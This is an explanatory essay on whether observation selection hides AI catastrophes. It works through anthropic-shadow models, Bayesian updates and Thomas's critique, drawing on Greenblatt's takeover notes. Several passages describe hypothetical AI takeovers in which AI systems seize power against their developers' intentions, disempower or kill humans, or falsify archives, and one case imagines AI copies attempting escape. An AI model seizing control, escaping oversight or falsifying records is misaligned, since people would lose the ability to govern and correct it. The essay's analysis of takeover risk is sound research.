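# Whether observation selection hides AI catastrophes that leave human or AI observers

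## What it means for a catastrophe to be hidden from observers

A survey of centenarians cannot include people who died young. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, describes a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is little or no evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because the researcher would presumably have found ten such people even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had lived to 100, their survival would have been good evidence for the diet. The medical histories could be identical in both surveys, but they would differ as evidence because the ten people were chosen in different ways.

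Some writers see a similar problem in humanity's record of survival. No civilisation can look back on an event that killed everyone in it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that risk estimates based on the observed frequency of asteroid impacts or supervolcanic eruptions are therefore too low. The term "anthropic shadow" now has two meanings. Thomas uses it for the set of past catastrophes that observers could not find in their own history. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Anthropic shadow* uses it for the underestimate of risk that supposedly results. Thomas accepts that the set exists but denies that it leads to an underestimate.

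Writers have also applied the idea to artificial intelligence. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, a forum post of May 2025, asks what the world would look like if advanced AI were close and the anthropic shadow were already in effect, and predicts increasingly strange and unlikely events. Extending the idea from asteroids to AI is a large step, however, because an AI catastrophe might leave human survivors, the AI systems themselves, or both. An asteroid that kills every human leaves no other mind on Earth that could read the geological record.

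### Selection effects, censoring and observers

A selection effect is a gap in the evidence caused by how someone gathered it. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002), gives the example of a fishing net that lets small fish escape. A catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, is then little evidence of how many shorter ones are in the pond. The next example is the 1936 election poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which took addresses mainly from telephone books and car registries. The poll under-counted poorer voters and forecast a large win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide.

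An observation selection effect is a limit on the evidence anyone can find that arises because someone must exist to find it. Bostrom distinguishes it from other selection effects with an anecdote from Francis Bacon. A man looks at a temple painting of sailors who escaped shipwreck after making vows to the gods, and asks where the painting shows those who made vows and drowned. Nobody could see the drowned sailors, but people on shore could have noticed that they were missing, so Bostrom does not count this as an observation selection effect. The survey of centenarians is not one either, because relatives and doctors outlive many of those who die young.

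A catastrophe is censored for a group of observers if it leaves nobody in that group able to record it. The group always needs to be specified, because people outside it may still be able to record the event. For example, a shipwreck with no survivors is censored for the crew, but people at the port can still record the loss.

An observer is a mind that can examine the record of its own past. Thomas quotes a functional version from a 2019 study of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, which proposes counting a species as an observer if it can collect and analyse reliable data on its own survival. Neither definition requires a human body. Bostrom's *Anthropic Principles*, the third chapter of the same book, goes further and says an intelligent observer might not be alive, in that it might have no metabolism and be unable to reproduce. The physicist Brandon Carter, who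 coined "anthropic principle" in 1974, later said he meant it to cover any extraterrestrial or "non-human future-terrestrial" civilisation as well as the human one. Philosophers disagree about whether an observer must be conscious. Bostrom's wording suggests that it must, but a system could meet the 2019 definition even if it were unclear whether it was conscious.

### Who could look back after an AI catastrophe

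In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a slightly narrower definition. It covers cases where AI systems that go badly against their developer's intentions seize effectively all power, but excludes power gained through deals with humans that the systems largely honour. Greenblatt treats human extinction separately and guesses that it would follow about a quarter of such takeovers.

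In the bleakest case, everyone dies and no mind remains. People might cause this with a weapon that AI helped them design, or AI systems might kill everyone and then break down. Even total extinction would be censored only for observers on Earth. An observer elsewhere might still see it because, as Bostrom points out, a region with no observers may be visible from one that has them.

Humans might instead die while AI systems survive. In Greenblatt's account, the AI systems could cause this without wanting anyone dead, because their industry could expand until it boiled the oceans or took the biosphere apart for materials. The catastrophe would then be censored for humans. If the AI systems count as observers, it would not be censored for them, since they would still exist, quite possibly with detailed records of what happened.

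The remaining outcome is disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. A very weak preference for keeping humans alive might be enough to produce it, because Greenblatt estimates that keeping them alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that the AI systems would eventually command. (He adds that the survivors might be living in a shelter while the environment outside is destroyed.) Humans might also lose control gradually, as firms and governments hand more and more decisions to machines. In either case, both humans and AI systems could still study what happened, though they might do it badly, since a gradual loss is hard to date and the AI systems in charge could falsify the archives. That is a problem of poor evidence, which historians face in other forms, rather than censoring, because the people who would examine the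 evidence are still there.

### Nobody left, or nobody in the same position

Calling an AI catastrophe hidden can mean either that nobody would be left to see it or that nobody would be left in the position people occupy today, that of a human in a world AI has not taken over. Every AI takeover is hidden in the second sense, however many people live through it, because the survivors are by definition no longer in such a world.

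The second standard counts too many catastrophes as hidden. Nobody whose house has burned down is in the position of a person whose house is intact, yet a house that has stood for forty years is some evidence that fires on its street are rare, because the owner could have found it burned down. Similarly, people alive today could have found themselves disempowered, so the fact that they have not is also some evidence. The special problem of missing observers arises only when a catastrophe would leave nobody at all, because then nobody could have observed a different result.

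Bayes' rule gives the weight of such a result. For two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E, it can take the form of a ratio:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The left side is the odds between the hypotheses after seeing the evidence. On the right, the first bracket is the odds beforehand, and the second is the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each hypothesis. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have tails on both sides, and ten tosses all give tails. A two-tailed coin was certain to give this result and a fair coin had a 1 in 1,024 chance of it, so the odds are now 1,024 to 1 that the coin has two tails.

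The same arithmetic applies to disempowerment. To use invented numbers, let A be the hypothesis that AI had a 50% chance of disempowering humanity by now, and B the hypothesis that the chance was 1%. People who find themselves still in control have observed something with a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.99 under B, so the odds move towards B by a factor of about two. If someone counts only humans in worlds without a takeover as possible observers, both probabilities become 1 and the odds don't change, but only because that person has assumed the outcome that should count as evidence.

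The absence of an AI takeover so far is still not strong evidence about the risk of one. If everyone agrees that AI systems were until recently too limited to take over, then a takeover by now was unlikely under every serious hypothesis, and its absence shifts the odds between them very little.

Whether an AI catastrophe is censored, and for whom, is a separate question from whether censoring would bias an estimate of the risk. If an event would have killed every possible observer, any observer who checks will find that it has not happened. The probability of that finding might therefore seem to be 1 whether the risk is high or low. Ćirković and colleagues hold that the historical record misleads in such cases. Thomas answers that the existence of somebody who can check is itself evidence of low risk, as it was for the cohort picked young. Which view is right affects how reassured anyone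 should be by the claim that past technologies proved safe.

### Counting observers

A catastrophe may also leave fewer observers, or observers of another kind. Whether their number matters to a risk estimate depends on how an observer should reason about being one among many. The reference class is the set of observers from which one treats oneself as a random draw. Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* includes people of different centuries and both sexes in the class and excludes rocks. It lists chimpanzees and superintelligent computers among the possible borderline cases. Often the boundary makes no difference. Bostrom imagines one hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside. Ten of the blue cells hold polar bears, and the other cells hold people. A prisoner who knows that she is not a bear should put the chance that her cell is blue at 80/90,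 whether or not bears belong to the class. The boundary matters when the total number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true, as it does with AI takeover, which could leave no observers, a few, or an enormous number.

An observer who follows the self-sampling assumption (SSA) reasons as if she were randomly selected from all the observers in her reference class who actually exist. If all hundred cells hold human prisoners, each prisoner should be 90% confident that her cell is blue.

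Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If one hypothesis has twice as many observers as another, SIA doubles its starting odds relative to the other. Bostrom finds this implausible but grants that some of the deeper criticisms of anthropic arguments rely on it.

The two assumptions give different answers in another of Bostrom's cases. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin and, depending on the result, creates either one man with a black beard or two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark, and each man knows how the machine works. Under SSA, a man who wakes in the dark should give the one-man world a probability of 1/2, because the coin was fair. Under SIA he should give it 1/3, because the other world contains twice as many men. Then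 the lights come on and he sees that his beard is black. A black beard was certain in the one-man world and had a probability of 1/2 in the two-man world, so by Bayes' rule the odds of the one-man world double. Its probability rises to 2/3 under SSA and to 1/2 under SIA.

SSA gives a different answer if the machine would have put a rock in the second room instead of a white-bearded man. There is then one observer however the coin falls, so the man's black beard is not evidence about the coin, and the probability stays at 1/2. Under SSA, therefore, a man who knows which room he is in must also know whether the thing in the other room would count as an observer before he can say how the coin probably fell.

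Applied to human history, SSA leads to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity's early place among all observers makes a short future more likely. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* compares two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion, with starting probabilities of 5% and 95%. About 60 billion humans had been born when he wrote. Any given birth rank that early is a thousand times more probable if the total is 200 billion, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to about 98%. SIA favors the larger total by a factor of a thousand before birth rank is considered, which exactly cancels this shift. Bostrom thinks the doomsday argument fails, but for a different reason.

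The calculation includes only humans. If the reference class also includes AI minds, a takeover that led to trillions of them would not count as a short future, and under SSA it would lose probability like any other populous future.

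## The anthropic shadow model when someone is left

The anthropic shadow model requires only the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that observers survive it, whereas the doomsday argument requires a count of everyone who will ever live. The chance of survival can be above zero, so the model also covers catastrophes that leave some observers alive. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) presented the first version of the model and argued that nobody can learn from Earth's past alone how often catastrophes strike other habitable planets. Ćirković's 2010 paper with Sandberg and Bostrom applies the same formulas and numerical example to human extinction.

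### Surviving a supervolcano

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of an eruption on the scale of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago and may have reduced the human population to around 1,000. They call the chance that such an eruption happens in a given period p, and the chance that humans survive it q. For a period of a million years, they suppose that p is 0.5 and q is 0.1.

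Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets at the start of such a period. On 500 of them there is no eruption and life goes on. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on only 50. The period ends with 550 inhabited planets, 50 of which have an eruption in their past. Survivors therefore find an eruption in 1 case out of 11, or about 9%, although the chance of one was 50%. In general:

frequency that survivors expect to find = pq / (1 − p + pq)

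The numerator is the chance of an eruption that humans survive. The denominator is the chance that humans are alive at the end of the period, either because no eruption occurred (1 − p) or because they survived one (pq). The paper gets the same expression from Bayes' rule, using as evidence the existence of intelligent observers today, which was certain if there was no eruption and had probability q if there was one.

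Dividing the true chance by the frequency that survivors find gives the factor by which their record understates the danger:

p / [pq / (1 − p + pq)] = (1 − p + pq) / q

With the paper's numbers this is (0.5 + 0.05) / 0.1 = 5.5. Survivors would find an average of one eruption in eleven such periods, instead of the five or six expected from a chance of 0.5. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the actual probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times the initial estimate. Thomas finds that statement hard to interpret and takes the initial estimate to be the frequency in the survivors' record. He agrees that people who already knew p should expect to find so few eruptions, but denies that people who don't know p should multiply the frequency they find by 5.5, because their survival is also evidence that p is low.

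The factor falls quickly as survival becomes more likely. For p = 0.5 the values are:

| Chance of survival (q) | Frequency survivors expect to find | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

The factor is larger for rarer events, but it cannot exceed 1/q. If q is 0.1 and the chance of an eruption is 0.01, the factor is 9.9, just under the limit of 10. If humans have an even chance of surviving, it stays below 2, and if they have a 90% chance, it stays below 1.12. So even if the model is entirely right, the understatement is small for catastrophes that usually leave survivors.

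At the other extreme, where q is 0, the factor is infinite, and Ćirković and colleagues say that historical estimates then deserve no confidence. Their main example is vacuum decay, a speculative change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that particle colliders would not set it off, because cosmic rays had hit the Earth and Moon with far more energy for 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues rejected this argument in 2010 because nobody could have survived to observe a different outcome. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom had already looked for evidence other than survival. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. Earth formed fairly late, which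 suggests that the rate is below one in a billion per year.

### One AI catastrophe that has not happened

Volcanoes erupt repeatedly, but a full AI takeover might happen only once, and none has happened so far. The observed frequency is therefore zero, and multiplying it by the correction factor of 5.5 leaves it at zero. The model can still show how much the absence of a takeover should shift someone's belief between hypotheses about the danger.

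Let the hazard h be the chance that a catastrophe would have happened by now. Let the observer ratio s be the number of observers left after a catastrophe, divided by the number there would have been without it. Suppose two hypotheses start equally likely, one with h = 0.5 and the other with h = 0.05. These numbers are invented because no one has measured h or s.

An ordinary update uses the probability of no catastrophe, 1 − h, which is 0.5 under the high-hazard hypothesis and 0.95 under the low-hazard one. The probability of low hazard therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or about 0.66.

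Someone who takes the existence of observers as given makes a different calculation. She sets aside the outcomes in which nobody is left, and asks how much of the remainder is free of catastrophe:

P(no catastrophe, given that observers exist) = (1 − h) / (1 − h + hs)

The denominator is the same as in the supervolcano model, with h in place of p and s in place of q. If s is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67 for the high-hazard hypothesis and 0.95 / 0.975 = 0.97 for the low-hazard one, so the probability of low hazard rises only to 0.59.

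| Observer ratio (s) | Likelihood if h = 0.5 | Likelihood if h = 0.05 | Final probability of low hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The absence of a catastrophe is evidence unless s is exactly 0. When s is 0.9, the update is almost the same as the ordinary one.

The correction also matters less here than a factor of 5.5 might suggest. Before any evidence, the average of the two hazards is 0.275. The ordinary update lowers it to about 0.205, while the strongest possible correction, at s = 0, leaves it at 0.275, about a third higher. Correcting for missing observers can cancel the reassurance that people draw from survival, but it cannot by itself raise their estimate of the hazard above where it started.

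The result also depends on the choice of hypotheses. If one of them is a very high hazard, finding no catastrophe counts heavily against it even when the chance of survivors is small. Suppose the two hazards are 0.99 and 0.01, and s is only 0.1. The probability of low hazard still rises from 0.50 to 0.92, compared with 0.99 in the ordinary update, because if the hazard were 0.99, about nine in ten of the remaining observers would have a catastrophe in their past.

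The 2010 paper also has a version for a series of possible disasters. Each has an unknown chance α of happening and an unknown chance β of being lethal, which is 1 − q in the earlier notation. The probability that observers still exist after N occasions and have k disasters in their past is:

[N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

If k is zero, the last term equals 1 for any value of β. A record without disasters therefore provides no evidence about how lethal they would have been. Humanity's record contains no AI takeovers, so a value for s must come from another source, such as an analysis of what a takeover would involve.

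The formula has a further consequence that the paper does not mention. Because α and β appear in separate terms, and the paper starts with every combination of them equally likely, the estimate of α is the same as it would be if no disaster could kill anyone, so the understatement factor disappears. This version counts the survival of observers as part of the evidence, whereas the factor of 5.5 comes from taking their survival as given.

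### A chance or a ratio

In a single world, s is the chance that a catastrophe leaves any observers. Across many worlds, s is the number of observers in the worlds that had a catastrophe, divided by the number those worlds would otherwise have had. The formula is the same, but the value of s may differ between the two cases.

Suppose that an AI catastrophe was certain to leave 1,000 people out of eight billion. If there is only one world, s is 1, because somebody was bound to be there to see the result. Those alive today can make the ordinary update. If there are many such worlds and an observer reasons as a random draw from everyone alive in them at this date, s is about one in eight million. Nearly all observers would then be in worlds without a catastrophe, even if the hazard was 0.5, and finding oneself in such a world would be almost no evidence of low hazard. If the catastrophe instead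 disempowered all eight billion and killed nobody, s would be 1 on either reading. (It could exceed 1 if AI minds also count as observers.)

The paper's main example uses the single-world meaning, since q there is a probability of survival. For a series of disasters, the paper also mentions a "world ensemble", in which the probability of survival becomes a density of observers. Reed relies on the ensemble idea in a paper on nuclear close calls. If many worlds exist, Reed argues, observers are disproportionately in worlds that avoided a nuclear catastrophe, so the lack of one here doesn't show that the historical risk was low.

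According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the single-world version works only if people reason as if their existence were guaranteed. The many-worlds version needs a very large number of inhabited planets and a narrow reference class, limited to observers at the same point in their planet's history. The post calls this choice arbitrary and notes that it is unclear what "the same point" would mean for an alien species. It could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, or 100,000 years after the first language.

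If the class also includes later generations, a catastrophe that kills most people may not be rare in observers' histories. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, another forum post, relays Michael Vassar's observation that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, and the survivors would rebuild. If such wars were likely and the rebuilt population was large enough, a randomly chosen observer would probably live after the first war and could find traces of mass death in the ground. The same would hold for an AI catastrophe from which humans recovered, but not for permanent disempowerment if the AI systems kept the human population small.

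### Whose survival counts

The 2010 paper defines q as the probability of human survival, but the evidence it uses is the existence of "intelligent observers". The difference hardly matters for asteroids and supervolcanoes, which would spare no other minds on Earth. Ćirković nonetheless noted in 2007 that the observers in question need not be human in form or ancestry. An AI takeover could separate three things that q might measure:

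- the chance that the human species survives
- the chance that humans survive who can keep and examine records
- the chance that any mind survives that can keep and examine records

Suppose, purely for illustration, that of every 100 possible takeovers, 75 would leave humans alive, 50 would leave humans able to study what happened, and 95 would leave either such humans or AI systems that could do so. The first figure matches Greenblatt's guess that about a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction. The table uses these shares as q in the supervolcano formula with p = 0.5, and as s in the single-world update with hazards of 0.5 and 0.05.

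| Who must survive | Share of takeovers | Understatement factor | Final probability of low hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any humans | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.63 |
| Humans able to keep records | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| Any mind able to keep records | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.65 |

With these numbers, someone who counts only humans with working archives as observers should make a noticeable correction for the anthropic shadow, while someone who also counts AI systems can almost ignore it.

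Which share to use depends on which survivors could have found a different result, since the worry is that nobody could have. Bare survival is enough for a while, because people in a shelter would know that they had lost control of the world outside. After several generations it may not be enough, because descendants without schools or archives might not know that their ancestors once governed themselves, and a historian among them could not recover the date or the cause. The ability to keep records is therefore the better test for events in the distant past. AI is a recent hazard, so the first two rows of the table would probably be closer together for AI than they are here.

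Whether to use the third row depends on whether AI systems count as observers. If they do, an AI takeover that they survive also lacks the long gap without observers that deepens the shadow of natural disasters, because the surviving systems are already there when it ends. Ćirković and colleagues point out that a large impact may both kill existing observers and delay the evolution of new ones, with recovery taking tens of millions of years. Someone looking back from today could not find such a disaster in the recent past, although a similar one might show up in much older rocks.

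What we can learn from the Cold War's close calls similarly depends on what one nuclear launch would have led to, according to a comment in the discussion *the anthropic principle five short examples*. If a launch would have caused rapid extinction, the close calls may have involved improbable luck that survivors were bound to find in their past. Selection explains much less if a launch would usually have left many survivors.

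### A hazard that people build

The model fits supervolcanoes better than it fits AI. Ćirković and colleagues assume that p and q are constant over the period. This is reasonable for eruptions, whose causes change slowly, and it makes the record of past eruptions useful for predicting future ones. They leave changes in the hazard, and in the chance of surviving it, to later research. *Against Anthropic Shadow* likewise limits its analysis to events whose risk has probably not changed much.

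AI hazard has no such history, because nobody could have lost control of the world to an AI system in 1950, and the chance of it now depends on what AI systems companies and governments build and how they guard them. A commenter on a web forum made this objection in August 2010, soon after the paper appeared. He thought the shadow could bias an estimate only under narrow conditions, one being that the event is random. He ruled out the Singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence, because it would depend on human development and would not strike at random.

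The objection holds for the factor of 5.5, which corrects a rate, but it does not rule out the formula with h and s. Ćirković wrote in 2007 that the effect applies to catastrophes that are random "in the epistemic sense", meaning that the people estimating the risk cannot predict them. A takeover could depend entirely on human choices and still be unpredictable to them. Calculating h also does not require a constant rate. If the chance of a takeover was zero in one year, 1% in the next and 4% in the year after, then h for the three years is 1 − (1 × 0.99 × 0.96), or about 0.05.

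The greater difficulty is that h describes only the past. Someone could know its value exactly and still have little idea of the chance of a takeover next year, when more capable systems will be in use. For a supervolcano, the past hazard and next year's hazard are almost the same. For past AI systems, h was also probably small under any serious hypothesis. With hazards of 0.02 and 0.002, the ordinary update raises the probability of low hazard only from 0.500 to 0.505. A correction for missing observers could remove at most that increase of half a percentage point.

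The chance that someone survives may also be changing. A fairly limited system that escaped control would probably leave many people alive, while a much more capable one might leave nobody. In that case, people would have survived to see most of the catastrophes that could already have happened, so the absence of such catastrophes deserves close to its full weight as evidence. The censored catastrophes would lie mainly in the future. The supervolcano model also treats each period as independent, so an eruption that people survive doesn't change the chance of the next. That may not hold for AI, because developers who survived a serious loss of control might stop or tighten their safeguards, though they might also carry on as before.

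Finally, the bias affects only estimates that come from the record of survival. Ćirković and colleagues expect it for hazards whose frequency people estimate largely from evidence on Earth, and they note that deep history provides little evidence about man-made dangers in any case. Even for asteroids, they write, telescope searches now matter more than counting craters. A telescope can find an asteroid large enough to kill everyone before it arrives, so the search doesn't depend on what past generations survived. Tests of AI systems have the same advantage, to the extent that they measure dangerous abilities directly.

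People still appeal to the record of survival when they discuss AI. The forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* responds to those who point to the many failed predictions that the world would end. Citing the 2010 paper, it replies that people would not be around to notice if one had come true. If the model is sound, that reply works for predictions of total extinction, but it does not apply to a failed prediction that AI would seize control by a certain year and leave people alive, because the survivors could have seen it happen.

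## Thought experiments against correcting for missing observers

The supervolcano model correctly implies that survivors will usually find fewer eruptions than the true rate would lead them to expect. Thomas argues that they should still take the frequency they find at face value. In his view, a person's beliefs should depend on the evidence she has, and it does not matter in itself that she could not easily have had different evidence. He defends this with a series of imaginary cases, from an ordinary coin to a planet where an eruption can kill everyone, and argues that none of the differences between one case and the next affects the estimate.

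### The fishing net and the barking dog

The fishing net analogy is the most natural argument for correcting for missing observers. Humans could not have found an eruption in their past that killed everyone, just as a net with six-inch holes could not have caught a small fish.

In Thomas's version, someone carefully designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and Sarah, who is fishing with it, knows this. She still could not have caught a small fish, but the six-inch holes are now strong evidence that the pond has none. Since she could not have caught a small fish in either version, that cannot be why the evidence is weak in the original. It is weak there because the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish.

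Humans also have two pieces of evidence. They exist at a late date, and no fatal eruption came before them. Once they know that they exist, the absence of a fatal eruption adds nothing, just as the catch adds nothing once Sarah knows about the holes. But their existence at a late date may itself be evidence about the eruption rate, and the fishing net example cannot show whether it is.

Thomas therefore starts again with an example in which Jacob tosses a coin of unknown bias many times to estimate its chance of landing heads. Suppose he gets 8 heads in 20 tosses. This result is most probable if the chance of heads is 0.4, and more tosses at the same frequency would strengthen the evidence for a value close to 0.4. Unless Jacob ruled out such values at the start, enough tosses should make him confident that the chance is near the frequency he observed.

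In an extended version of the example, Jacob's dog, Gemma, has a 1/2 chance of barking each time she sees heads. The probability that she stays quiet through 8 heads is (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. This probability is the same whether the coin is fair or heavily biased, so it cancels out in Bayes' rule. Gemma's silence would be evidence of few heads if Jacob had lost count, but because he knows the number of heads, it gives him no further information about the coin.

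### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

In the volcanic version, an eruption replaces heads and a fatal eruption replaces a bark. Jack lives on an Earth with one inhabitant per generation. Each generation counts as one period of the supervolcano model, with the same p and q. Jack knows q and that many generations came before him, and he wants to estimate p from the geological record. Mars has a parallel line of inhabitants who face no risk of extinction. Jill, Jack's contemporary there, learns everything he knows about Earth.

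A fatal eruption would have prevented Jack's existence, but Jill could still have observed a dead Earth from elsewhere. If missing observers distorted the evidence, Jack's estimate of p should differ from Jill's. Thomas finds no reason why it should. Both can know how eruptions work, what happened in Earth's history and that the other exists, and each can know "I am either Jack or Jill". Jack's only further evidence is that he is Jack. That could affect his estimate only if he were more likely to be Jack under some eruption rates than under others. But the shared evidence leaves the same two possibilities open under every rate, and the natural view is that they are equally likely.

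Thomas rejects the reply that Jack, unlike Jill, can tell without looking that no eruption ended life on Earth. He argues that Jack's reason, like Jill's, is that Earth has an inhabitant in the present generation. Jack has to learn that he is that inhabitant, because for all he could know beforehand, he might have been Jill. A subjective Bayesian, who allows people considerable freedom in choosing their starting probabilities, might let Jack begin with uneven odds of being Jack. Thomas thinks the odds must be even, and that such freedom would in any case give no reason to treat Jack differently from Jill.

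The comparison between Jill and Jacob is more contentious. An eruption can change how many people ever live, but a dog's bark presumably cannot. This might matter because, as in the doomsday argument, learning one's place among all people can be evidence for a smaller total. If a coin toss decides how many people exist, Jacob's confidence in heads can match the known chance either before or after he learns who he is, but not both. SIA would remove the conflict by giving more weight to worlds with more people.

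Thomas argues, without relying on SIA, that once Jacob knows who he is, his credence should match the known chance, whatever he would have believed in the bizarre condition of not knowing who he was. Otherwise, Thomas argues, nobody could reason about an ordinary coin toss without first working out how it might affect the number of people in the world. He expects readers to dispute this, and a committed supporter of SSA might well do so.

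### Why the two effects cancel

Thomas sums up his result in three claims about events that might end all life:

- (A) Life's long survival is evidence that such events are rare.
- (B) Given that life has survived, the observed frequency is evidence for a true rate higher than itself.
- (C) The two effects cancel, so the whole record is evidence for a true rate close to the observed one.

The 5.5-fold correction comes from (B) alone. The next example keeps the 10% chance of survival but puts (A) back. Suppose Jack finds one eruption in the past 11 periods and is deciding whether the true rate is 1/2 or 1/11 per period.

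| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 1/2 | Probability if the rate is 1/11 | Rate favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.391 | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survives | 0.386 | 0.099 | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.0005 | 0.039 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the effect of the shadow. Among survivors, one eruption in 11 periods is what a rate of 1/2 would typically produce, so learning the frequency shifts the odds towards the higher rate. But the update in the top row had already shifted them much further the other way. The net result of 72 to 1 is exactly what Jacob would get from a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses.

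A longer record does not justify the correction. With two eruptions in 22 periods, the frequency favours the higher rate by about 15 to 1, but survival favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1. Thomas compares looking only at the middle row to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. Someone who tests negative may still be more likely than not to be ill if almost everyone in her position is ill.

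If every eruption is fatal, Jack will find none. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that such a record deserves no confidence, whereas Thomas says Jack should believe that p is close to zero. An estimate of zero is probably too low, since a chance cannot be negative, but so is an estimate of zero for the chance of heads when a coin has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. In the online discussion of Thomas, a commenter, Trammell, compares this to a place where it has never rained. People there should start with a guess at the chance of rain and lower it as the dry spell lengthens, rather than put it at zero, and they should estimate the chance of a fatal catastrophe in the same way.

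### Two earlier estimates reworked

Thomas makes the same objection to the 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, which estimates the yearly chance that natural causes will drive humans extinct. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a constant yearly extinction rate µ, the probability of lasting that long is e^(−200,000µ). That probability is 0.998 if µ is one in 100 million, and less than one in a million if µ is 7 in 100,000, so humanity's age favours the lower rate by about a million to one.

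Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worry that a species may need a long time before it can examine its own past, so any species that can do so will find a long safe period behind it. They therefore also calculate the probability of surviving until now given that humans become observers at some point. Thomas considers the extreme case in which becoming observers takes exactly 200,000 years. Survival until now then has a probability of 1 whatever the extinction rate, so it provides no evidence about that rate.

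Thomas answers that becoming observers is itself evidence of survival and belongs in the calculation. The full evidence is that humans have survived until now and have already become observers. Its probability is the chance of surviving this long multiplied by the chance that a species which survives this long has become an observer. For natural hazards, Thomas assumes that the second factor does not depend on µ, so it cancels when he compares rates, and the million-to-one ratio returns. People learned from fossils and rocks that observers take a long time to evolve, and he sees no reason to discount this discovery because they could not have found otherwise.

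Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 estimate for vacuum decay changes too. Their method assumes that observers evolved and uses only the late formation of Earth as evidence. It gives an average of at least 2.5 billion years between such events, at 95% confidence. When Thomas adds the fact that no such event has reached Earth in the 13.7 billion years since the big bang, the minimum rises to about 4.5 billion years. Correcting for the anthropic shadow had therefore somewhat overstated the danger.

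### An AI system in Jill's place

An AI system that could outlive humanity would be in Jill's position, because it could find itself in a world that humans had lost, as Jill could have found a dead Earth. Suppose that such a system and a human historian both know that no takeover has happened and have the same information about how AI was built and guarded. If Jack and Jill should agree about volcanoes, the AI system and the historian should agree about the hazard of AI. Humanity's survival would then be the same evidence about that hazard whether or not the AI system counts as an observer, or even exists. In the earlier example with hazards of 0.5 and 0.05, the probability of low hazard would rise from 0.50 to 0.66 for every value of the observer ratio, including zero.

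The comparison requires the AI system and the historian to have the same evidence. If the AI system knew, for instance, that copies of it had tried to escape and failed, it should give a higher estimate than the historian, but she should raise hers too if she obtained the logs showing this. Access to the logs explains the difference, and it would matter just as much if both were certain to survive a takeover.

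Jill would also exist whatever happened on Earth, but the AI system might not. A system able to survive a takeover might exist only because companies had built something powerful enough to attempt one. In that case its existence is evidence about the hazard, but humans can see that the system exists, so they have this evidence too.

### Taking one's own existence as given

Toby Crisford reached the same conclusion two years before Thomas, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*. His example is a planet where catastrophes kill nobody, but each has some chance of turning the sky permanently from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. The inhabitants would be wrong to raise their estimate of the catastrophe rate on the grounds that planets with blue skies tend to have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate would predict. Jacob would make the same mistake if he adjusted for the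 dog.

The sky example shows that a record can be biased on average and still need no correction. Suppose there are a million planets at each of the two rates in the table above, and each eruption has a 90% chance of turning the sky green. After 11 periods, about 39,100 planets have a blue sky and exactly one eruption in their past. Only about 540 of these have the higher rate, and they have seen fewer eruptions than expected at that rate. Nearly 99% have the lower rate, so an inhabitant who estimates the rate directly from the record will usually be close to the true rate.

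If the eruptions killed people instead of changing the sky, the numbers would be the same. A defender of the correction therefore needs to explain why it matters that nobody could have observed the other outcome. One explanation is that people should treat their own existence as certain. They could never have observed their absence, so they should not be surprised that they exist or learn anything from it. Treating existence as certain removes the top row of the table and leaves only the shadow.

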